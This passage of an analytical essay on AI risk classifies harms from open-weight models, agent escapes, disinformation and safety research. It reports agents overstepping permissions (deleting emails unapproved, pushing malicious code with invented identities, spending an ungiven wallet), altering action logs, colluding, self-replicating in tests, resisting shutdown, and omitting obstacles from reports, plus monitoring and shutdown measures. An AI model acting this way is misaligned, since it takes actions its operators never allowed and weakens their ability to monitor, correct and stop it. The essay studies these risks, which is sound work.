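With a seven-month lead, the safeguards in the illustration prevent 57 per cent of the attacks if defenders prepare, but only 29 per cent if they don't. Shortening the lead from ten months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, to four months, the bottom of its latest range, more than doubles the number of attacks on prepared defenders.

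In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues say has similar abilities, so the restriction gave defenders a head start of about four months.

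A security fix protects users only once it reaches their computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. In such cases, defenders help attackers when they publish a fix and then delay delivering it.

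The lead helps less where preparation is slow. A software company may be able to repair a flaw in days, but building up vaccine production or changing how suppliers screen orders would probably take years. A four-month lead might therefore do little more than delay the danger of biological attacks, and how much the delay matters depends on how much models help attackers.

A closed lab still has reason to keep its safeguards after an open-weight model has caught up with one of its older models. By then the lab usually has a stronger model, and the safeguards on that model delay a new set of attacks. At any moment, safeguards limit access to the abilities that the best closed models have and the best open-weight models lack. These abilities become more advanced over time, and anything less advanced is already available without safeguards.

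Models that can run on home computers lag further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Until they catch up, an attacker who wants to use the best open-weight model needs to rent or own more powerful machines. A company that rents out such machines might notice the misuse, but might not if its customers' activity is private.

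### What openness gives in return

Closed models do not keep out every attacker either. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, most of it closed, to plan attacks. Semafor adds that Anthropic's chief executive thinks open models may pose a higher risk but suggests safety tests for all powerful models. An open-weight model should be compared with the closed models that an attacker could get to help him. Casper and colleagues say the size of this difference remains unclear.

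Openness also allows safety research that requires direct access to a model's weights. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in January 2025 let independent researchers study a system near the frontier. Such scrutiny is a best-shot good, because one researcher who finds a flaw can tell everyone. However, the developer can correct the flaw only in later versions.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone else, and no supplier can withdraw it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack of July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, calls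 this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

Papadatos's argument is more convincing than Delangue's for hospitals, though perhaps not for a company full of AI engineers. Every attacker can use the same altered model, but each defender has to install, run and maintain its own protection. Delangue would be right if one firm's defence could spread as easily as an altered model, which may be possible for some kinds of defence, such as a shared list of known attacks.

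Another benefit of open-weight models is competition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both open-weight, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Investors worry that the closed labs' profit margins will suffer. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were cheaper than the closed models they matched. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and its closed counterpart cost $15.17, while DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 and its counterpart cost $12.50.

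Low prices help customers and reduce the market power of a few large companies. They also help attackers, who can try more targets for the same money, and they may leave closed labs with less to spend on safeguards. It is hard to say whether the benefits or the harms are larger, and the answer may well differ between fraud, where cost matters a lot, and an attack by a well-funded state.

Most models are below the threshold for any catastrophic harm, so releasing their weights brings these benefits with little loss of safety. Above the threshold, a delayed release would still bring much of the benefit. In the illustration, holding back the weights for six months while defenders made repairs would cut the number of attacks from 92 to 45, and researchers and businesses would still get the model afterward. But every developer at that level would have to wait, because the first to publish would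 end the delay for all of them.

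## Classifying agents that act outside their permitted limits

In the cases so far, someone looked for a model to help them cause harm. An AI agent can also cause harm that nobody wanted, by doing things the people running it haven't allowed.

An *agent escape* happens when an agent acts beyond its authorised bounds and its operator cannot readily stop it. Escapes range from a single unapproved action to an agent running copies of itself on other people's machines. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a small one. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them without waiting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

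Agents exceed their permitted limits much more often than they escape. SmarterArticles also reports a study by Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded their users' permission in 19.2 per cent of test runs. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An operator can easily stop many agents that overstep, so neither figure is a count of escapes.

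### A thousand and three chances

If the harm to avoid is the first escape anywhere, any single deployer running a sufficiently capable agent could cause it. The independent-chances rule therefore applies, and the overall chance of avoiding the harm is the product of each deployer's chance of avoiding an escape.

In an invented illustration, three labs each have a 0.1 per cent chance of an escape in a given year from the agents they run themselves. A thousand deployers use the labs' models, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance. The chance of at least one escape is

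1 − 0.999³ × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.8 per cent

| Change | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| The labs remove all their own risk | 9.5% |
| One deployer becomes 100 times as risky | 10.7% |
| A safer model halves every deployer's chance | 5.2% |

In this illustration, most of the risk comes from deployers who are each ten times safer than a lab. An analyst who mistook it for a weakest-link risk would consider only the riskiest actor, a lab, and put the danger at 0.1 per cent. Perfect care inside the labs would reduce the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, while a better model would reduce it by 4.6. A lab therefore helps most by improving the disposition of the model it supplies, meaning how the model tends to behave when, for example, something blocks its work.

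Suppose each of the 1,003 actors would lose $1 million from an escape anywhere. A deployer that halved its own chance of an escape would save itself about $45 a year on average and save the others a total of about $45,000, so most deployers would free-ride. A lab whose model halved every deployer's chance would save itself about $46,000, which gives it a much stronger reason to act, though the whole group would benefit by about $46 million. When an escape would mainly hurt the operator, the operator has a strong reason to prevent it, as Yue did with her own email.

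### Where escapes have happened

Some evidence suggests that disposition varies a lot between models. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, having deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

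Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. None were among the 44 runs that used the other five models. Since the tester was the same throughout, the models' dispositions probably explain much of the difference. But the nine runs are not independent evidence, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

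A model's behaviour also depends on the setup around it. After the attack on Hugging Face that same month, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the computer systems around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If every deployer's chance in the illustration fell a hundredfold, the total would drop to 0.4 per cent. A deployer that builds its own setup may lose this protection without knowing it.

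The illustration may also overstate how safe the labs are. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page, dating from January to October 2026. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems went rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. In December 2025, scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency.

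If each lab's chance of an escape were 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the total would be 34 per cent, and removing the labs' risk would reduce it to 9.5 per cent. The three labs and the thousand deployers contribute equally when each lab's chance is about 3.3 per cent. Above that figure, a lab that wants to prevent a first escape should start with its own test environments.

It is hard to tell whether the real labs are above or below 3.3 per cent, because labs look for incidents and sometimes publish them, while a small firm may never notice one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases occurred during real use, and it cannot rule out much worse ones that companies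 missed or did not disclose.

### One flaw, many deployers

The figure of 9.8 per cent assumes independent failures, which is doubtful when many deployers share a model.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If it does, each deployer has a 1 per cent chance of an escape during the year, and otherwise the chance is zero. Each deployer's overall chance is still 0.01 per cent. The table leaves out the labs' own agents and compares three ways a thousand deployers could each have that chance.

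| How the deployers fail | At least one escape | Ten or more escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9.5% | Practically never |
| Ten models with separate flaws, 100 deployers each | 6.2% | Practically never |
| One model with one possible flaw | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The average number of escapes is 0.1 a year in every row. If all the deployers share one model, the independence assumption overstates the chance of at least one escape almost tenfold, but it also misses a real chance that ten happen in the same year. Whether deployers should use several models therefore depends on how bad one escape would be. The shared model is the safest of the three arrangements if a single escape would be a catastrophe, and the most dangerous if responders could handle one or two escapes but not ten.

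A shared flaw may need a trigger, and deployers can share the trigger too. In the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another on an improvised message board. OpenAI concludes that agents which rarely gave up on seemingly impossible tasks turned to increasingly risky methods. If an outage made the same job impossible for a thousand deployers, their agents might all look for a way round it at once. The lab can train the model to stop and report the problem, which benefits every deployer that adopts the new version.

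Agents can also lead one another to exceed their limits, so one agent's failure makes the next more likely. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board. These agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. One agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to. In AISI's exercise, too, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others.

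But agents that share a model do not all behave alike. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, and some refused on ethical grounds. The shared-flaw row in the table allows for this variation, since a flawed model in that row leads to an escape at only one deployer in a hundred.

### Tests of self-replication

The most serious kind of escape is *self-replication*, in which an agent copies its weights and required software to other machines and runs the copy without human supervision. Some researchers test whether agents can do this, and others test whether they tend to do it.

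RepliBench, AISI's test of models' ability to self-replicate, has 86 tasks covering the separate steps involved, with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers. AISI argues that a model that cannot do all the steps probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all would succeed. In *SOCK* (2025), eight models succeeded in 65 per cent of model-task pairings, but the benchmark counts even copying a local file as a simple form of self-replication.

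Palisade Research tested AI self-replication from start to finish in May 2026. Its agents had to break into a computer, install a working copy of a model there, and let the copy attack the next computer. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within a year the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's best models, and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them deliberately vulnerable computers to attack. Palisade also built a simulator in which an agent makes 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that this is an upper limit, because the simulator assumes an endless supply of equally weak targets.

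Tests of inclination give the agent some other goal and record what it does. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents ordinary jobs, such as balancing the load across servers, and tracked whether they decided to copy themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a threat, an automated process that kept shutting down the services the agents had deployed. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the Shutdown Resistance benchmark used more than 100,000 trials on 13 models to test whether they would subvert a shutdown.

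These situations are all staged, so a replication in one of them is not an incident. METR leaves tests designed to provoke misbehaviour out of its catalogue. Good behaviour in a staged test is also weak evidence of good behaviour in real use, since Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The tests are most useful for identifying models above the capability threshold for self-replication, and Palisade's results suggest that the number of such models is growing quickly.

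### Detection, hosting and shutdown

After an agent escapes, someone has to notice, the owners of other computers have to keep it off their machines, and someone has to shut it down.

Detecting agents that act outside their limits is close to a best-shot problem, as is detecting a hidden flaw in a model. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on that test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI received an internal alert on 19 July and traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

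Noticing an escape and responding to it are separate stages, like writing a fix and installing it, so whoever notices must also reach someone who can act. One team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response to a security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings.

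What agents report can make detection easier or harder. In November 2026 OpenAI said its newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests the newer models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

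Such a model may be less likely to escape but harder to catch when it does. As a hypothetical example, if it escaped 30 per cent less often but each escape was 50 per cent more likely to go unnoticed, unnoticed escapes would rise by 5 per cent. Failing to mention a missing file is far less serious than hiding an escape, but an operator who does not know that a task is blocked cannot step in before the agent tries something riskier.

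Keeping an agent off other computers is a weakest-link task. Once the agent has left its operator's machines, it needs only one host to supply computing power, whether that host is careless, deceived or hacked. If it approaches 50 hosts and each independently keeps it out 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all 50 keep it out is only 61 per cent. Few hosts may have machines large enough to run the largest models, which would make the task much easier, but a small model could run almost anywhere.

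Shutting down an escaped agent becomes a weakest-link problem when it spreads beyond its operator's machines. Until then, the operator can stop it alone. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its first alert, although the agents had by then been misbehaving for up to three days. Once there are copies elsewhere, responders must remove every one, because any that remains can make more. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) makes this point about shutting down a single infected computer. If responders have an independent 95 per cent chance of removing each copy, they have about a 60 per cent chance of removing all of ten copies and less than a 1 per cent chance of removing all of a hundred.

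Speed therefore matters more than the number of people who eventually help. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind an alert of the highest severity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it is working towards automatic shutdown. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. This works well on a developer's own computers, but the developer may be unable to control a copy running on someone else's. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide responsibility for agents among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and conclude that none can make agents safe alone.

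### Would one escape be a catastrophe?

The rule for the whole risk depends on how likely an escape is to survive attempts to contain it. Call that chance s. If actor i has a chance qᵢ of an escape, and each escape independently survives with chance s, the chance of at least one uncontained escape is

1 − (1 − s·q₁)(1 − s·q₂)…(1 − s·qₙ)

The table applies this to the 1,003 actors.

| Chance that an escape survives | Uncontained escape within a year | Within ten years |
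|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.8% | 64% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If every escape survives and does catastrophic harm, safety depends on preventing the first one, and the independent-chances rule describes the whole risk. If responders contain nearly all escapes, most of the harm is the damage each one does before it is contained. This damage adds up across escapes, so the problem is close to a total-effort one. An official can then accept some failures and pay for whatever reduces the damage most cheaply.

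Security experts who think escapes can be contained point to practical obstacles. Palisade's agents had to move a file of about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer that large would probably be noticed on a well-monitored company network. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told Live Science that the largest models cannot feasibly copy themselves yet because they need so much computing power. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test computers to "soft jelly" and expects much less frightening results on a real company's network with even moderate monitoring.

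METR reached a similar conclusion in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, after studying agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March 2026. It judged that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. The companies gave METR unusual access, although any of them could have withdrawn without public notice.

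The main opposing argument is that this could change quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. None of the agents in its 44 incidents had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their logs, but METR's sources did not include the July attack. In that attack, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", agents altered records of their actions, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

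The experts are more convincing about the agents seen so far. The July agents operated for days before OpenAI understood what was happening, and the company still stopped them. But those agents were trying to score well on a test, so OpenAI's success is weak evidence that agents trying to survive could be stopped. Even an escape that can be contained may do a lot of damage first, for example if it reaches a hospital's systems.

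For now, the harm from escapes fits a total-effort classification better than a weakest-link one, which assumes that one escape means catastrophe. The classification should change once a model can survive a determined attempt to shut it down, even if no such escape has happened. Developers could test for this ability with regular shutdown drills. One team would run an agent on an isolated network with instructions to keep itself running, and another team, given no advance warning, would try to find and stop every copy.

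## Classifying disinformation

*Disinformation* is false or manipulative content that people spread to influence others. Most of its harm comes from volume. One more fabricated story on a website full of them changes very little, while a single agent that nobody can shut down could be a disaster. This suggests classifying disinformation as a total-effort problem. But people want three kinds of protection from it, and these follow different rules: a smaller volume of such content, labels on AI-made content, and filters that keep disinformation out of their feeds.

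Very many actors can produce disinformation because it requires little capability. Small open-weight models are capable enough, and people can also write fake news stories without a model.

### When one provider stops

Suppose an AI provider supplies 30 per cent of the false content on some topic and manages to stop all of it. If its users gave up, the total would fall by 30 per cent. If 80 per cent of them moved to other tools and produced as much as before, it would fall by only 6 per cent. In general, when a provider with a share s of the material stops, and a share d of its output moves elsewhere, the total falls by

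s × (1 − d)

| Share that moves elsewhere (d) | One provider with 30% stops | Providers with 90% stop together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −30% | −90% |
| 20% | −24% | −72% |
| 80% | −6% | −18% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the total-effort rule. In the bottom row, restraint achieves nothing until every provider takes part, which is the weakest-link rule that applied to misuse. Two analysts who disagree about which rule fits disinformation may therefore disagree only about the value of d.

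A 6 per cent cut in the production of disinformation may reduce readers' exposure to it by less than 6 per cent. If people read a fixed number of randomly drawn posts on a topic, and half the available posts are false, removing 6 per cent of the false ones lowers the false share of what they read from 50 to 48.5 per cent. If nine posts in ten were false, the share would fall only from 90 to 89.4 per cent. When most posts are already false, the first providers to hold back therefore reduce exposure less than later ones do.

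Nobody has measured d, but there is evidence that it is well above zero. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports referred to Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back a year after the company exposed it and also tried other companies' video-making tools.

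These cases cannot show how large d is, because someone who gives up after a refusal writes no progress report. Some operators also seem to find the alternatives inferior. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that disguised their location to use ChatGPT even though Chinese models were available to them.

Some disinformation doesn't depend on volume. A forged recording of a candidate on the eve of a vote might do great damage by itself, and the forger needs only one tool that will make it. In 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested how easily people could get such forgeries. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six chatbots in the text part of the study declined to endorse false claims about elections,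 but every tool that the researchers asked for false images, video or audio produced something convincing. When they asked a tool from the video company Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary post. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back.

The supply of tools for a forgery of this kind is a weakest-link problem. The response is closer to a best-shot problem, since one authoritative denial can correct the record for everybody if it arrives in time to reach the people who saw the fake.

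### Production and exposure

Music offers an analogy. The streaming service Deezer has reported receiving tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, a large share of all its uploads. Those tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. AI's share of uploads therefore greatly overstates its share of listening.

The analogy is imperfect, since people choose songs they expect to like, whereas a false story may spread because it alarms them. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the low figure partly reflects the company's filtering rather than listeners' taste.

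Still, influence operations show a similar gap. In one that OpenAI linked to the Russian network Rybar, a user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six accounts each posted one. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since all the tweets came from the same batch, the difference was probably due to the accounts rather than the writing. The Chinese operators claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or about 0.3 per cent, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

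Operations did better when they reached people through outlets that already had an audience. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes Iranian operators who invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators' social media comments attracted little attention. Antoniuk also reports that a few of the Russian operation's false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them. OpenAI rated the Russian operation at Category 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports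 for their superiors, and much of the material came from local researchers who did not know whom they were working for.

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its product does little harm. Operations it failed to catch might also be more successful. But Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view from wider evidence. They report that only about 1 per cent of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is classed as AI-made, and that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. That figure of 1 per cent is probably too low, because AI-made text and images are hard to recognise.

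Production of AI-generated election content has risen quickly since 2024 where somebody pays for the audience. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The figure for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000. One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. The average of more than $600,000 per advertisement is far more than a video made with AI should cost, so most of the money presumably bought airtime. Not every such advertisement is deceptive, and the spending figures don't measure how many votes the advertisements changed.

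An official who wants to know whether disinformation is getting worse should therefore measure how many people see it and for how long. The number of fake posts or banned accounts can rise tenfold while exposure hardly changes.

### Labels: what a missing mark proves

A *watermark* is a signal that a generator embeds in its content and that software can later detect. A *provenance record* is information attached to a file about its origin and edits. Either can support two different conclusions.

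If a picture carries a generator's mark, a viewer can conclude that AI made it. Each generator that adds marks makes more pictures identifiable, whatever the others do, so this use follows the total-effort rule. Concluding that an unmarked picture is genuine requires much more, because a single generator that leaves its pictures unmarked makes that conclusion unreliable.

How badly it fails depends on who makes the pictures. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pictures online come from AI, and 50 generators are equally popular. *Ordinary users* pick a generator without thinking about marks, while *forgers* look for one that adds none. The table shows the chance that an unmarked picture came from AI if nobody removes marks.

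| Generators that add marks | If ordinary users made the AI pictures | If forgers made them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 19 of 50 | 13% | 20% |
| 49 of 50 | 0.5% | 20% |
| All 50 | 0% | 0% |

Marks on generated pictures help more against ordinary users as more generators add them, but they do nothing against forgers until every generator does. Until then, they also give false confidence, because viewers who know that 49 out of 50 generators add marks will tend to trust a picture without one.

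The second row matches the best available count. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent and adequate labelling of deepfakes in 8 per cent. Coverage can also shrink. Gemini put a visible watermark on its pictures when the Brennan Center tested it in the spring, but not when the Center repeated its tests in October 2026. California's AI Transparency Act now requires companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer free detection tools, but the chatbots that the researchers tested after it took effect still failed to recognise AI-generated images.

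The last row of the table probably can't be achieved anyway. Bengio and colleagues note that skilled people can remove watermarks, especially when they use open-weight models. Labels also give viewers limited help, since in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified only from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent.

Marking genuine material instead avoids the weakest-link rule. If a newspaper's cameras digitally sign each photograph, readers can check that a picture came from the newspaper, no matter how many generators leave their output unmarked. The newspaper protects its own work, like the landowner who builds a dyke around his own land. But readers may start to distrust genuine material without a signature, such as a bystander's video from an old phone.

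### Filters: each platform protects its own users

A few large platforms decide what most people see. For example, three platforms might have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the audience, and each might block half of the false content. If the largest improves to 90 per cent, the share of false content that reaches the public as a whole falls from 50 to 26 per cent. If the smallest makes the same improvement instead, the share falls only to 46 per cent, and if the smallest stops filtering altogether, it rises to 55 per cent. Overall exposure therefore follows a total-effort rule, with each platform weighted by audience size. An individual user's exposure depends almost entirely on the platform he or she uses.

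A careless platform is much less dangerous with disinformation than a careless developer is with pathogens, because a propagandist who moves to an obscure platform loses most of the audience, while someone who wants help with a weapon loses little by using an obscure model.

Some content moves between platforms, as when people copy a post from one site to another, and operators move too. According to the Chinese user, platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi campaign's accounts in its first few days. The operators that OpenAI described in June 2026 had studied how Facebook detects coordinated accounts and planned to keep backups. The former Facebook engineer Frances Haugen told Xinhua that people can keep altering a post slightly until a version gets past the moderators.

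Detecting an operation is closer to a best-shot problem than filtering is, because one company's discovery can help all the others. OpenAI found a Russian operation aimed at Africa after a tip from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook pages. Only one company had to notice the operation first, although each removed what it controlled.

### Does cheap persuasion change this?

The evidence so far suggests that demand and distribution limit the harm from disinformation. Falsehoods were never very expensive to make, and people's attention does not grow when there are more of them. The opposing view is that AI newly allows propagandists to argue with each voter separately, for as long as needed, at almost no cost.

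Experiments support this view. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message by the same model. In a follow-up with one model, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations also have sizable effects on political behaviour.

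Personalisation, which worries many people most, made models only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive. Telling the model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence, or training it specifically to persuade, worked better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Training raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, matching a version of GPT-4o. If a lab made its own models less persuasive, propagandists could therefore still use an open-weight one.

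But Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

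Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. More exposure didn't seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

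On a hypothetical ballot, these effects are about 1 percentage point for quiet persuasion, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 21 points for the open conversation. If the 1-point estimate is right, quiet persuasion of a million users would change about 10,000 votes. Open conversations would need to reach only about 48,000 people to change as many, but each person would have to discuss that one policy at some length. In late September 2026, just before the midterm elections, only 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

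For now, the stronger view is that demand and distribution limit the harm. That view would weaken if many people began asking chatbots political questions, and there are signs of this. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. The view is also less certain because Velez and colleagues tested a deliberately restrained chatbot on a single issue, and because even a very small effect could decide a close election.

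If that change comes, the list of actors will change too. A company with a popular chatbot already has the audience that a propagandist with a persuasive model would still have to find. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Precautions at other companies could not have protected Grok's users from those claims.

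### What restraint earns

Suppose the false content in the displacement example costs society $100 million a year, in proportion to its volume. By stopping its share, the provider reduces that cost by $6 million. If it bears 1 per cent of the harm itself, it gains $60,000. A safeguard that cost $1 million would therefore be well worth it for society, but the provider would lose money on it and would also lose most of the affected customers to its rivals. Every provider faces the same calculation, so each has a reason to free-ride.

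A provider achieves more when its tool is hard to replace. If only 20 per cent of its users found a good enough substitute, the same decision would cut the total by 24 per cent. A company is most likely to be in this position when it is well ahead in something difficult, such as cloning voices or making realistic video, and the advantage lasts only until its rivals catch up.

If providers with 90 per cent of the market all stopped together, and 80 per cent of their users found another tool, the total would fall by 18 per cent. But with so few tools left, fewer users would probably find one. If only 40 per cent did, the total would fall by 54 per cent. An agreement among the largest providers is therefore worth having even if some small ones refuse to sign, which would not be true of an agreement to stop pathogen design.

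Platforms have a stronger reason to act than providers of generators, because a platform's filter mostly benefits its own users. Their main reason not to act is that alarming falsehoods can hold people's attention, which platforms sell to advertisers.

A chatbot company's restraint achieves the most when it refrains from steering its own users, since nobody else can undo that restraint. Participants in the experiment by Velez and colleagues rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations in each case. Their disapproval is a weak deterrent, because they still sent about as many messages as other participants during the eight weeks. Detection by outsiders may deter companies more. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people, so an independent auditor who regularly asks every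 major chatbot the same political questions could notice when one company's answers begin to shift, and could warn the users of all the chatbots.

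## Classifying safety research and software repair

An auditor who catches one chatbot company slanting its answers can warn everyone at once. The strongest candidates for the best-shot rule are also things one group can produce and share with everyone: a method for making models safer, a test for a dangerous ability, or the discovery of a flaw in widely used software.

But a discovery protects nobody until someone adopts it, and in 2026 two large efforts to repair software did much better at discovery than at adoption.

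### Project Glasswing

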